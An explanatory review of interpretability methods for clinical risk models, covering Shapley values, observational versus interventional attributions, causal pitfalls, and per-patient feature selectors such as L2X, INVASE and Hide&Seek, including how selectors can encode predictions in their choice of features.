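# Two notions of interpretability for clinical machine learning: the features that mattered for one patient, and the interactions a model has learned

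## What can it mean to interpret a predictive model?

In machine learning, interpretability is the study of how people can understand the predictions of a model fitted to data. In medicine, such models mostly estimate risks, such as a patient's chance of bleeding or of dying within five years. Researchers use the word "interpretability" in several senses. When the inputs are named clinical measurements, two matter most: knowing which features influenced one patient's prediction, and knowing which features the model combines, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A method that provides one kind of knowledge may not provide the other.

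A clinical prediction model is a function *f*. Its input is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), which are recorded facts about a patient such as age, blood pressure or a current prescription. Its output, f(x), is a risk between 0 and 1. A training procedure chooses f from a large family of functions so that its outputs match the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The procedure usually does not favour functions that a person can understand.

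A transparent model has a formula or rule set that a person can read and check in full. With a black-box model, a person can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation that connects them. In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a prediction. They point out that a neural network can remain uninterpretable even when its full computation is written out. Black boxes dominate image analysis and language processing. On other data, they only sometimes predict better than transparent models.

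Two more distinctions recur. A post hoc explanation is produced after a model has been trained, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The alternative is a model that is readable by design. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two distinctions are independent. A partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average output as one feature varies, is both post hoc and global. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a clinical guidance paper, uses both distinctions to classify methods.

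### A small model of bleeding risk

An invented model with three features makes the two notions concrete:

log-odds = −3 + 0.5K + 0.5D + 2KD + S

Here K is 1 if the patient has kidney impairment, D is 1 if the patient takes a certain drug, and S is 1 if the patient smokes. Each is 0 otherwise. The log-odds is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of bleeding. It rises with p, and modellers like it because the sum of terms can then take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The product KD is 1 only if the patient has kidney impairment and takes the drug.

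A doctor with a high-risk patient might ask why that patient's risk is high. A good answer lists the features that account for this one prediction, perhaps with a number for each. A researcher might instead ask whether the drug's effect depends on the kidneys. That question is about a relation between two features in the model as a whole, so its answer doesn't depend on the patient. Anyone who can see the formula can look for a product term. If a neural network gave the same eight outputs for the eight possible patients, we would need an interpretation method to answer either question.

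### The senses of the word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers repeatedly claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Lipton separated transparency, or how a model works, from post hoc explanation, or what else one can learn from the model, and then divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but deep learning offered no such guarantee.

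The bleeding model is easily simulatable and decomposable. A linear model with thousands of terms is not simulatable, so Lipton declined to call linear models interpretable as a class. Even a coefficient with a plain label can mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

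Others have tried to clarify the terms. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) write as philosophers about medical AI in *What is Interpretability?* They argue that complexity can make a network's output harder to understand but never inexplicable, since a long explanation is still an explanation. They define interpretation as something a person does to one explanation to get a more understandable one. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) propose a more practical test in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, and say it has an interpretation only if it is clear which intuitive question the statistic answers. In their view, most feature attribution methods, which score each feature's share in one prediction, fail this test because the methods disagree too widely to all be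 formalizing the same idea of importance. That argument shows that "which features are important?" is too vague a question to decide between the methods, though not that any particular method lacks a clear meaning.

For medicine, Imrie and colleagues sort post hoc explanations into five classes by the kind of information each one gives.

| Class | What the user receives | Example for a bleeding-risk model |
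|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | A measure of each feature's importance | How much kidney impairment, the drug and smoking each count |
| Example-based | Other patients whom the model represents as similar | The past patients closest to this one |
| Concept-based | A test for a concept that the user defines through examples | Whether a network's internal state differs between frail and robust patients |
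| Model-based | A second, more readable model that imitates the first | An equation or a set of if-then rules |
| Counterfactual | A similar, synthetic patient with a different prediction | The same patient without the drug, at low risk |

The boundaries between types are partly a matter of convenience. The van der Schaar Lab, the research group of one of the framework's authors, lists four types on its site and leaves out counterfactuals.

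In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (2026), Enouen and Liu divide the field differently, into three styles of reasoning, each based on one readable model. The additive style is based on the generalized additive model, or GAM, which sums one curve per feature. The logical style is based on the decision tree. The conceptual style is based on the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, though they admit that fewer researchers would call that model interpretable. They then classify each post hoc method by the style of reasoning it uses.

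Their survey mostly leaves out mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal parts of neural networks, because it differs from traditional methods in its assumptions and aims. The main difference is that traditional methods assume a single input feature already means something to the reader, as a blood pressure does and a single pixel does not. Traditional methods are also used to explain why a model made a prediction, in terms of which inputs contributed, while mechanistic methods are used to explain how, in terms of which structures inside the network control the output. Traditional methods are therefore meant to work on any model, whereas mechanistic methods are specific to one. Traditional methods tend to suit clinical risk models, because named clinical features usually mean something to the reader and a hospital may want to ask the same question about a neural network and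 a set of decision trees.

### Where the two notions fall

The doctor's question about why this patient's risk is high calls for a local, feature-based explanation. The researcher's question about the drug and the kidneys is global, and Imrie and colleagues assign it to model-based explanation. They note that feature-based methods typically try to isolate the importance of one feature, but that features often act jointly and an importance score does not directly describe their interactions.

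Enouen and Liu place the two notions much closer together. Both belong to the additive style. A feature attribution splits one prediction into a sum of shares, and a GAM with pairwise terms (a GA2M) writes the whole model as a sum of curves and joint effects. Adding terms increases flexibility but reduces readability. The two taxonomies therefore differ in how closely they relate the notions, and this difference is relevant to whether a single explanation could serve both.

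*Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) contrasts methods that attribute a prediction to individual features with methods that identify interactions. Attribution methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one input, and DeepLIFT, which divides a neural network's output among its inputs, can report each feature's contribution but cannot show whether the model is nonlinear or contains statistical interactions. These are joint effects that no sum of functions, each omitting one of the features involved, can reproduce. Methods such as GA2M and NIT (Neural Interaction Transparency, which separates the interactions a neural network has learned) concentrate on interactions, which may not be the explanation an application needs.

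Alaa and van der Schaar were arguing for their own proposal, a mathematical formula fitted to imitate the black box, and they overstated the second half of their claim. A GA2M contains a curve for each feature as well as its pairwise terms, so its user gets more than a list of interactions. The first half holds for any explanation that consists of one number per feature, because such a list cannot show that two features act together.

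### True to the model or true to the data

Even the doctor's question has two meanings when features are correlated. To score a feature, many attribution methods compare the model's output with and without it. But a trained model requires a value for every feature, so the method has to substitute a value for the one it removes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this for Shapley values, which measure a feature's average marginal contribution to a prediction over all possible orders of adding the features.

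Let A be the set of features whose values the method treats as known. The observational approach averages the model's output over people who share those values:

v(A) = E[f(X) | X_A = x_A]

The interventional approach holds the known values fixed and draws the others from the population at large, ignoring any correlation between the two groups:

v(A) = E[f(x_A, X_rest)]

Suppose a model uses kidney impairment and age, and we know only that a patient has kidney impairment. The observational approach averages the model's predictions over the ages of people with kidney impairment, who are mostly old, while the interventional approach averages them over everyone's ages. The two approaches give the same result if the features are independent.

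When features are correlated, interventional and observational attributions can disagree about whether a feature deserves any credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people in the United States, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The interventional values gave body mass index no credit. The observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use, and the other features' shares shrank accordingly. Interventional attributions are true to the model, while observational attributions are true to the data because they also reflect correlations among the features.

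Interventional values can depend on the model's output for patients with combinations of measurements that never occur. Observational values can lead a reader to focus on a feature even though removing it from the record would change no prediction.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the application, and they give an example for each side. To support the interventional value, they fitted a model of loan default and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is exactly how much resetting the feature changes the output. The interventional value is still the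 right quantity for a rejected applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's decision.

The other case concerns discovery. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps only a few features. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the observational values spread the credit back over the group. Part of this advantage came from the choice of model. When they switched to an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, interventional values did about as well, with seconds of fitting instead of six hours of computation.

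Suppose the hospital's records in the bleeding example also include anaemia, which often accompanies kidney disease but is not in the formula. An explanation that is true to the model gives anaemia a score of zero for every patient, while one that is true to the data may give it a positive score for an anaemic patient. A doctor who read that positive score as a description of the formula would wrongly conclude that the formula uses anaemia.

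### The causal reading

Neither kind of attribution shows how changing a feature would affect the patient. The label "interventional" can be confusing because it refers to changing the model's input, not to treating the patient.

A feature may be associated with an outcome in the training data because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because a third factor causes both. A model can use all three kinds of association equally well, and *Feature salience* (2026) notes that neither the model nor an attribution method applied to it afterwards can distinguish them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose that authors rarely state and that hold even less often.

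Lipton retells a well-known case in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. An attribution that credited asthma with lowering the risk would have described both the model and the data accurately, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would have put them in danger.

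Feature importance can also understate or overstate the effect of changing a feature. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compared standard Shapley-based importance with known causal effects in small simulated systems. When one feature affected the outcome only through a second, the first had low importance because the model could predict the outcome from the second, even though changing the first would have changed the outcome a great deal. A feature caused by the outcome had high importance, although changing it would have had no effect on the outcome. *FADO* proposes a network, trained on simulated causal systems, that estimates the effect of changing each feature. Its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true effects in simple linear simulations, but at 0.74 when a linear system contained hidden common causes, which are the norm in hospital records.

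The documentation of SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley-based explanation, includes the same warning. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article there by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's creator Scott Lundberg, cautions against assuming that the tool identifies what decision makers should manipulate to change outcomes. Some clinical papers now repeat the caution about their own results. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on live births after assisted reproduction, states that the high importance of embryo quality is not evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a birth. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, however, holds that interpretability can turn predictions into clinical insights, and cites a model for intensive-care patients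 with *E. coli* infections in which sedative use ranked among the most influential predictors. That ranking alone is no reason to withhold sedatives, because doctors sedate the sickest patients.

A partial dependence plot estimates the causal effect of a feature if the model's other features satisfy the back-door criterion, a condition that *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) takes from Zhao and Hastie. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and must not be consequences of the feature. For the drug in the bleeding model, kidney impairment and smoking would have to account for everything that makes both a prescription and bleeding more likely. If doctors prescribe the drug mostly to frail people, and nobody recorded frailty, then both terms that contain D mix the drug's effect with the effect of frailty.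 The product term 2KD establishes an interaction in the model, but a researcher also needs the causal assumptions, or a randomized trial, to call kidney impairment an effect modifier, a feature that changes the size or direction of the drug's effect in actual patients.

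## Which features mattered for this patient, and how does a method find them?

Without addressing causes, a doctor can ask which of a patient's recorded features account for the model's prediction. Attribution methods score every feature, so a model with 31 inputs yields 31 scores, and the doctor has to decide how many to read. Selection methods remove that decision by returning only a short list of features, but the list usually doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk.

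### A score for every feature

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of one patient's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

The coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. For a patient in the bleeding example who has kidney impairment and takes the drug, the coefficient for kidney impairment is close to 2.5 if nearly all the weight goes to copies that differ from this patient in one feature, because removing the impairment removes its own 0.5 and the joint term of 2. If all eight possible patients count equally, the coefficient is 1.5, because the joint term applies only to the half who take the drug. Both coefficients describe the same formula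 correctly, but over neighbourhoods of different widths.

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Let N be the set of all d features and v(A), as before, the model's expected output when we know only the features in A. Feature i then receives

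φᵢ = Σ over A ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which the features in A, and no others, come before feature i. The second is what feature i adds to the set A.

Suppose a patient has kidney impairment, takes the drug and smokes, so the log-odds is 1. If we treat an absent feature as 0, the log-odds starts at −3, which leaves 4 units to divide among the three features. Smoking adds 1 regardless of the order in which we add the features. Kidney impairment and the drug each add 0.5, and the later of the two also adds the 2 from their interaction. Each is the later one in half of the orders, so each contributes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on average.

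Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the starting point.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two. The explanation of an average of two models is therefore the average of their explanations.

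Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of properties. Local accuracy is their name for the efficiency axiom. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature that the explanation treats as absent. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses consistency to reject Saabas values, an older method that credits features only in the order in which a decision tree tests them. In the bleeding example, with absent features again set to 0, a tree that tested the kidneys first would give 0.5 to kidney impairment and 2.5 to the drug. A tree that tested the drug first would predict the same risks but swap the two scores.

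The uniqueness proof starts from a fixed v, as Sarpong and Commey stress, and the axioms don't help anyone choose one. Choosing v includes choosing between observational and interventional values and choosing a comparison group. Suppose we draw the values of absent features from a population in which a fifth of patients have kidney impairment, half take the drug and a quarter smoke, all independently. The starting point becomes −2.2, and the same patient's Shapley values are now 1.6 for kidney impairment, 0.85 for the drug and 0.75 for smoking. Kidney impairment and the drug no longer tie, because having a rare condition sets a patient further apart from the average than taking a common drug does. Both sets of values satisfy every axiom, so a report that gives Shapley values without naming the comparison group leaves out something the reader needs.

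Exact calculation requires v for every subset of features, and 31 features have more than two billion subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary black boxes, uses only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP and LIME still need thousands of model runs to explain one prediction, as Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Explain*.

### The smallest subset that suffices

*Learning to Explain* introduced a different goal, instance-wise feature selection, which means choosing for each patient separately a small set of features that suffices for the prediction. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, gives a strict definition. For a patient with record x, find the smallest set S for which

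p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) for every outcome y

where x_S contains only the values of the features in S. Someone who knew only those values would then assign the patient the same risk as someone who had read the whole record.

The smallest sufficient subset can vary between patients. Suppose the bleeding formula had no separate terms for kidney impairment and the drug, so that log-odds = −3 + 2KD + S. For a patient who takes the drug but has healthy kidneys, kidney status and smoking are enough, because the drug affects the log-odds only when the kidneys are impaired. For a patient who has kidney impairment and takes the drug, the subset must include all three features. For a patient with neither, smoking plus either of the other two is enough, so the smallest subset is not always unique. Global feature selection, which picks one list for all patients, would have to keep all three.

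Under the original formula, every patient's explanation must include all three features, because each one always shifts the risk a little. The same is probably true of most clinical models. Practical methods therefore accept approximate equality and either cap the number of features or penalize each one included.

Yoon also notes that the subset explains a model if y is that model's output, but shows which features predict patients' outcomes if y comes from their records. This matters when comparing the two best-known methods, because L2X learns from a model's outputs, whereas Yoon trained INVASE on recorded outcomes.

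### L2X

L2X, short for "learning to explain", replaces the thousands of model runs with a neural network trained in advance. This network, the selector, learns from many inputs how to choose k features for any new one. Chen and colleagues trained it to maximize the mutual information between the chosen features and the model's output, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output:

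I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S)] − E[log p(Y)]

The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so the selector only has to maximize the first. Chen and colleagues prove that, for each input, an ideal selector picks the k features that give the model's output the highest expected log-probability.

The obstacle is p(Y | X_S), which nobody can compute for a general black box. L2X substitutes a second network, the predictor, whose estimate we can write as q(Y | X_S). For any q,

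E[log q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log p(Y | X_S)]

with equality only when q matches p. The left side is a variational lower bound: training the predictor brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the selector raises it. One predictor has to serve every possible subset, because 31 features and k = 5 already allow 169,911 of them. It receives the full-length record with zeros in place of the unselected features.

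A second obstacle is that neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in the network's weights would change the result. Choosing a feature is all or nothing and has no useful gradient. L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. If the selector gives feature i the probability pᵢ, one draw computes

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) is random noise and uᵢ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The values C₁, …, C_d add up to 1. When the temperature τ is small (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), almost the whole total usually lands on a single feature, and it lands on feature i with probability pᵢ. The result is nearly a discrete choice but still varies smoothly with the weights. L2X makes k such draws, keeps each feature's largest value and multiplies the record by those values. Two draws can land on the same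 feature, so training sometimes works with fewer than k.

After training, an explanation takes one forward pass, which is one run of the selector from input to output, and the black box doesn't have to run. The k features with the largest weights form the list. But the user has to choose k, and every patient gets a list of the same length.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four synthetic datasets, where they knew which features mattered. The first three have ten independent, normally distributed features:

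- XOR: P(Y = 1) is proportional to exp(X₁X₂). Neither feature is informative without the other.
- Orange skin: P(Y = 1) is proportional to exp(X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4), so the class depends on the distance from the centre.
- Nonlinear additive: P(Y = 1) is proportional to exp(−100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)).
- Switch: X₁ clusters around 3 or −3, and its cluster determines whether the outcome follows the orange-skin formula on features 2 to 5 or the additive formula on features 6 to 9.

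They trained a neural network on each dataset and compared how highly different methods ranked the true features. L2X did best on the additive and switch data. On XOR it tied for best with SHAP and DeepLIFT, and on orange skin every method was close to perfect. L2X took much less time than SHAP or LIME to explain 10,000 inputs, even counting its training time. However, the experimenters set k to the number of true features, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

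In real data, the correct features aren't known in advance, so Chen and colleagues checked whether a model's prediction stayed the same when it was given only the selected features. They tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, giving it only the ten words that L2X had chosen from each review. The reviews average 231 words, but the prediction stayed the same for over 90% of them. People who read only those ten words agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. For images of handwritten 3s and 8s, a network given only four of the 49 patches in each image made the same prediction as it did from the whole image 95.8% of the time. These results show that the selection carries enough information to recover the prediction. They are weaker evidence that the network relied on the selected features, partly because of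 encoding, a fault in which the choice of features itself signals the prediction.

### INVASE

A fixed k is awkward in medicine, where one patient's risk may rest on two features and another's on five. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, removed it by letting the selector decide on each feature separately. The method trains three networks together:

1. The selector reads the patient's full record and outputs a probability for each feature. A weighted coin flip for each one, known as a Bernoulli draw, then decides whether to keep it.
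2. The predictor receives the kept features, with zeros for the others and a list of which ones the selector kept. It estimates the outcome.
3. The baseline network estimates the outcome from the full record.

The selector's loss for one patient is

log(baseline's probability for the true outcome) − log(predictor's probability for it) + λ|S|

The first two terms estimate how much information the selection has lost. Averaged over patients, they approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the risks based on x_S differ from those based on x. The last term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every feature kept.

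Suppose λ is 0.1 and the baseline gives the true outcome a probability of 0.7. If the predictor reaches 0.6 with two features, the loss is 0.15 for the lost information plus 0.2 for the features, or 0.35. If a third feature brings the predictor up to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.3, so the third feature is worth keeping. A fourth would raise the loss unless it improved the prediction further. At λ = 0.2, the third feature would not be worth keeping, because it would add 0.2 to the loss and recover only 0.15.

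INVASE trains its selector with a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it doesn't need a smooth version of the coin flips. After each round of flips, training shifts probability from combinations with a high loss to those with a low loss. The gradient is the average of the loss times ∇ log π(S | x), where π(S | x) is the probability that the flips produce S. Subtracting the baseline from the loss reduces noise, because some patients' outcomes are hard to predict from any set of features and the selector shouldn't be penalized for that.

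In the lecture slides *New frontiers in machine learning interpretability*, van der Schaar replaces the baseline network with an existing black-box model, using a model of death from Covid-19 as the example. The reference point is then the model that the doctor actually uses.

Yoon tested INVASE on six synthetic datasets with 11 features, similar to those used to test L2X. In the first three, the same features matter for everyone. In the other three, the sign of X₁₁ determines which of two formulas applies. Each cell below gives the percentage of relevant features found, then the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant.

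| Dataset | INVASE | L2X | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1: product of two features | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 13.8 / 86.2 | 60.4 / 39.6 |
| Syn2: squares of four features | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 |
| Syn3: four curves added together | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 90.9 / 9.1 |
| Syn4: switches between Syn1 and Syn2 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 65.2 / 31.9 |
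| Syn5: switches between Syn1 and Syn3 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 62.9 / 33.7 |
| Syn6: switches between Syn2 and Syn3 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 71.2 / 28.8 |

Part of INVASE's advantage over L2X on Syn4 and Syn5 comes from the test design. Three features matter for half of the cases and five for the rest, so any method that selects a fixed number of features, k, must make mistakes. On Syn6 five features always matter, and the gap is narrower. Yoon also mistakenly lists k = 4 for Syn1. Only two features matter there, so at least half of the four selected would be wrong, and L2X's perfect score must come from a run with k = 2.

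INVASE had weaknesses too. On Syn4, about a quarter of the features it chose for the three-feature cases were irrelevant. On Syn5, it almost never chose X₁₁ for those cases, although X₁₁ determines which formula applies. With 89 irrelevant features added, for a total of 100, it found 66.3% of the relevant features on Syn4, and 40.5% of the features it chose were irrelevant. The added features reduced L2X's performance more on the simple product of Syn1, where the share of relevant features it found fell from 100% to 6.1%.

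For the clinical tests, Yoon used 40,409 patients with heart failure from the MAGGIC collection, with 31 features each, and 38,001 participants in prostate cancer screening trials, with 106 features each. Yoon measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | With INVASE | Without selection |
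|---|---|---|
| Death within 3 years, heart failure | 0.722 | 0.720 |
| Death within 5 years, heart failure | 0.740 | 0.730 |
| Prostate cancer death within 5 years | 0.637 | 0.629 |
| Prostate cancer death within 10 years | 0.673 | 0.657 |

The gains are small and the figures have margins of 0.005 to 0.008, so although Yoon describes this as a consistent improvement, it is safer to conclude only that dropping features did not harm prediction. The other selection methods Yoon tried did worse. For the three-year heart failure model, AUROC fell to 0.637 with LIME and 0.609 with L2X, while a Lasso, which picks one list of features for all patients, reached 0.692.

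These tests measure only prediction, since nobody knows which features truly mattered for a given heart failure patient. The selector gave features an average selection probability of 42.5%, or about 13 of the 31 for a typical patient. The average was 53% for patients with diabetes and 39% for those without. Thirteen features are easier to take in than 31, but still a lot for a doctor to weigh for one prediction. A higher λ would shorten the lists but probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

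### Selecting regions instead of pixels

Selection has a different problem on images, where a small set of pixels can be enough for a prediction without explaining it. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) show this in *From Pixels to Perception*. They hid 80% of the pixels in small photographs using an evenly spaced grid that ignored the content. A classifier trained on the masked images still reached 94.6% accuracy, against 95.8% with the full images. The remaining pixels were enough only because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information.

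Their method, P2P, therefore selects regions. A standard algorithm first divides the image into about 100 patches that follow visible edges. A selector then gives each patch a probability of being kept, taking into account which patches tend to belong together. A Gumbel-softmax draw uses these probabilities to keep or black out each whole patch. The classifier makes its prediction from the remaining patches alone, so P2P is interpretable by design rather than a post hoc explanation of another model.

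The user sets a level of certainty, such as 99%. P2P starts with a small share of the image and reveals more in steps until the classifier's probability for some class reaches that level. On a ten-class set of everyday photographs, it kept about 40% of each image on average and reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for a black-box model given the whole image. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, its accuracy was lower than the black box's, at 68.7% compared with 71.2%. The pixels P2P selected also fell on the object more often than those selected by rival methods. On the everyday photographs, 47.0% of them did, compared with 36.4% for the next best method and 25.5% for random selection.

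Grouping could also work for hospital records, where several blood tests may measure the same underlying problem. The certainty rule would be harder to apply. A model can be almost certain that a photograph shows a clock, but a patient's risk of dying may really be 30%, and then even the full record would not make the model 99% certain either way. For a risk model, the natural stopping point is when the prediction from the subset comes close to the prediction from the full record, as in the definition of instance-wise selection.

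### Hide&Seek

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to tables of named features and change how the selector removes one. Their selector, Hide, gives each feature j a mask mⱼ between 0 and 1. The predictor, Seek, receives a blend:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here x̂ⱼ is a value drawn at random from that feature's distribution in the data. A mask of 1 keeps the patient's own value, and a mask of 0 replaces it with x̂ⱼ. Because the blend varies smoothly with the mask, ordinary gradient training works without randomly sampling each mask value as 0 or 1. A random replacement also looks like a normal measurement, so the predictor cannot easily tell which features the selector removed. Replacing them with zeros would make the removed features easy to identify, which makes encoding easier.

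The loss includes a penalty proportional to the average mask. The penalty's weight starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict well before they learn to use fewer features. A strong penalty at the start can trap them in a poor solution. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask exceeds 0.5, so the number of selected features varies by patient, as in INVASE.

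On versions of Yoon's three switching datasets, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and 3% or 4% of the features it chose were irrelevant. INVASE found 83% to 90%, falling short almost entirely because it missed the switch feature X₁₁. Training on 10,000 cases and explaining another 10,000 took Hide&Seek five seconds and INVASE an hour and 19 minutes. L2X took three seconds but did far worse than in Yoon's tests. On the dataset based on the product of two features, it found 30% of the relevant features, whereas Yoon had reported 100%. That gap suggests that L2X's performance depends heavily on its setup, so its scores in either comparison deserve some caution.

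Hide&Seek's advantage was less clear on realistic data. Ellinson and colleagues used the same kinds of formula to generate artificial outcomes from the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated. Hide&Seek still had the best overall scores on the three switching datasets, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On the sum of four squares, INVASE made no errors, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features. Hospital records also contain many correlated measurements, so these results are probably a better guide to clinical performance than those on independent features.

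A test on breast cancer data used 100 genes from 572 tumours to predict four molecular subtypes. Hide&Seek ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 highest, and earlier research had linked both genes to breast cancer. INVASE and SHAP also ranked them highest, while L2X had neither in its top ten. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns average importance across tumours and doesn't test whether the genes selected for any single tumour were the right ones.

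Vandenhirtz and Vogt object to partial masks because a classifier can still use a pixel that a mask has only dimmed. In Hide&Seek, a feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, even though the predictor receives a blend containing 40% of its value. Unlike dimming alone, the random part of the blend hides much of that information, but an unselected feature may still have influenced the prediction.

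### What each method costs and asks of its user

| Method | Output for one patient | Cost per explanation | What the user must set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A weight for each feature in a local linear model | Thousands of model runs | Width of the neighbourhood, number of samples, number of terms |
| Kernel SHAP | A Shapley value for every feature | Thousands of model runs | Treatment of absent features, comparison group, number of samples |
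| L2X | The top k features | One pass through the selector | k |
| INVASE | A subset of varying size, with a probability for each feature | One pass through the selector | The penalty λ |
| P2P | Regions of an image, and a prediction made from them | Several passes, as it reveals more of the image | The required certainty |
| Hide&Seek | A mask value for each feature, and a subset of varying size | One pass through the selector | The final weight of the penalty |

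The four methods with selectors also need training before they can explain a prediction, and a hospital that updates its risk model would have to retrain an explanatory selector. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on the new model straight away. A small risk model can run thousands of times quickly, so the difference in speed may hardly matter for one patient in a clinic, but it matters more to a researcher who wants explanations for all 40,000 patients in a registry.

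## When does a per-patient selection mislead?

L2X and INVASE both score a selection by how well a second network can predict from it. That network's input contains the values of the selected features, but it also reveals which features the selector picked. The selector can therefore encode the answer in its choice of features, so that a list of irrelevant features scores highly. A doctor who reads that list will wrongly assume that the prediction comes from the values of the listed features.

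### An answer hidden in the choice of features

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which a selector has to explain predictions of whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. The selector reads the whole record, then returns the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. A predictor trained alongside it soon learns that receiving a height means pneumonia. Its diagnoses are then as accurate as those from the full record, although neither height nor hair colour is a sign of pneumonia.

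*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector can encode the outcome in its choice of feature. Since the selector reads the full record, it can predict the most likely outcome itself. If there are at least as many features as outcomes, it can reserve one feature for each outcome and select the one for the outcome it predicts. The predictor learns which feature stands for which outcome and never needs the feature's value. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises each selected feature. Selecting three relevant features would make predictions no more accurate and would add the penalty for two more features, so the penalty that keeps explanations short also favours this encoding.

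The same trick could work for risks. The heart failure data has 31 features, so a selector could divide patients into 31 risk bands and assign a different feature to each. Each patient's list would contain a single clinical measurement, and the predictions would lose little accuracy.

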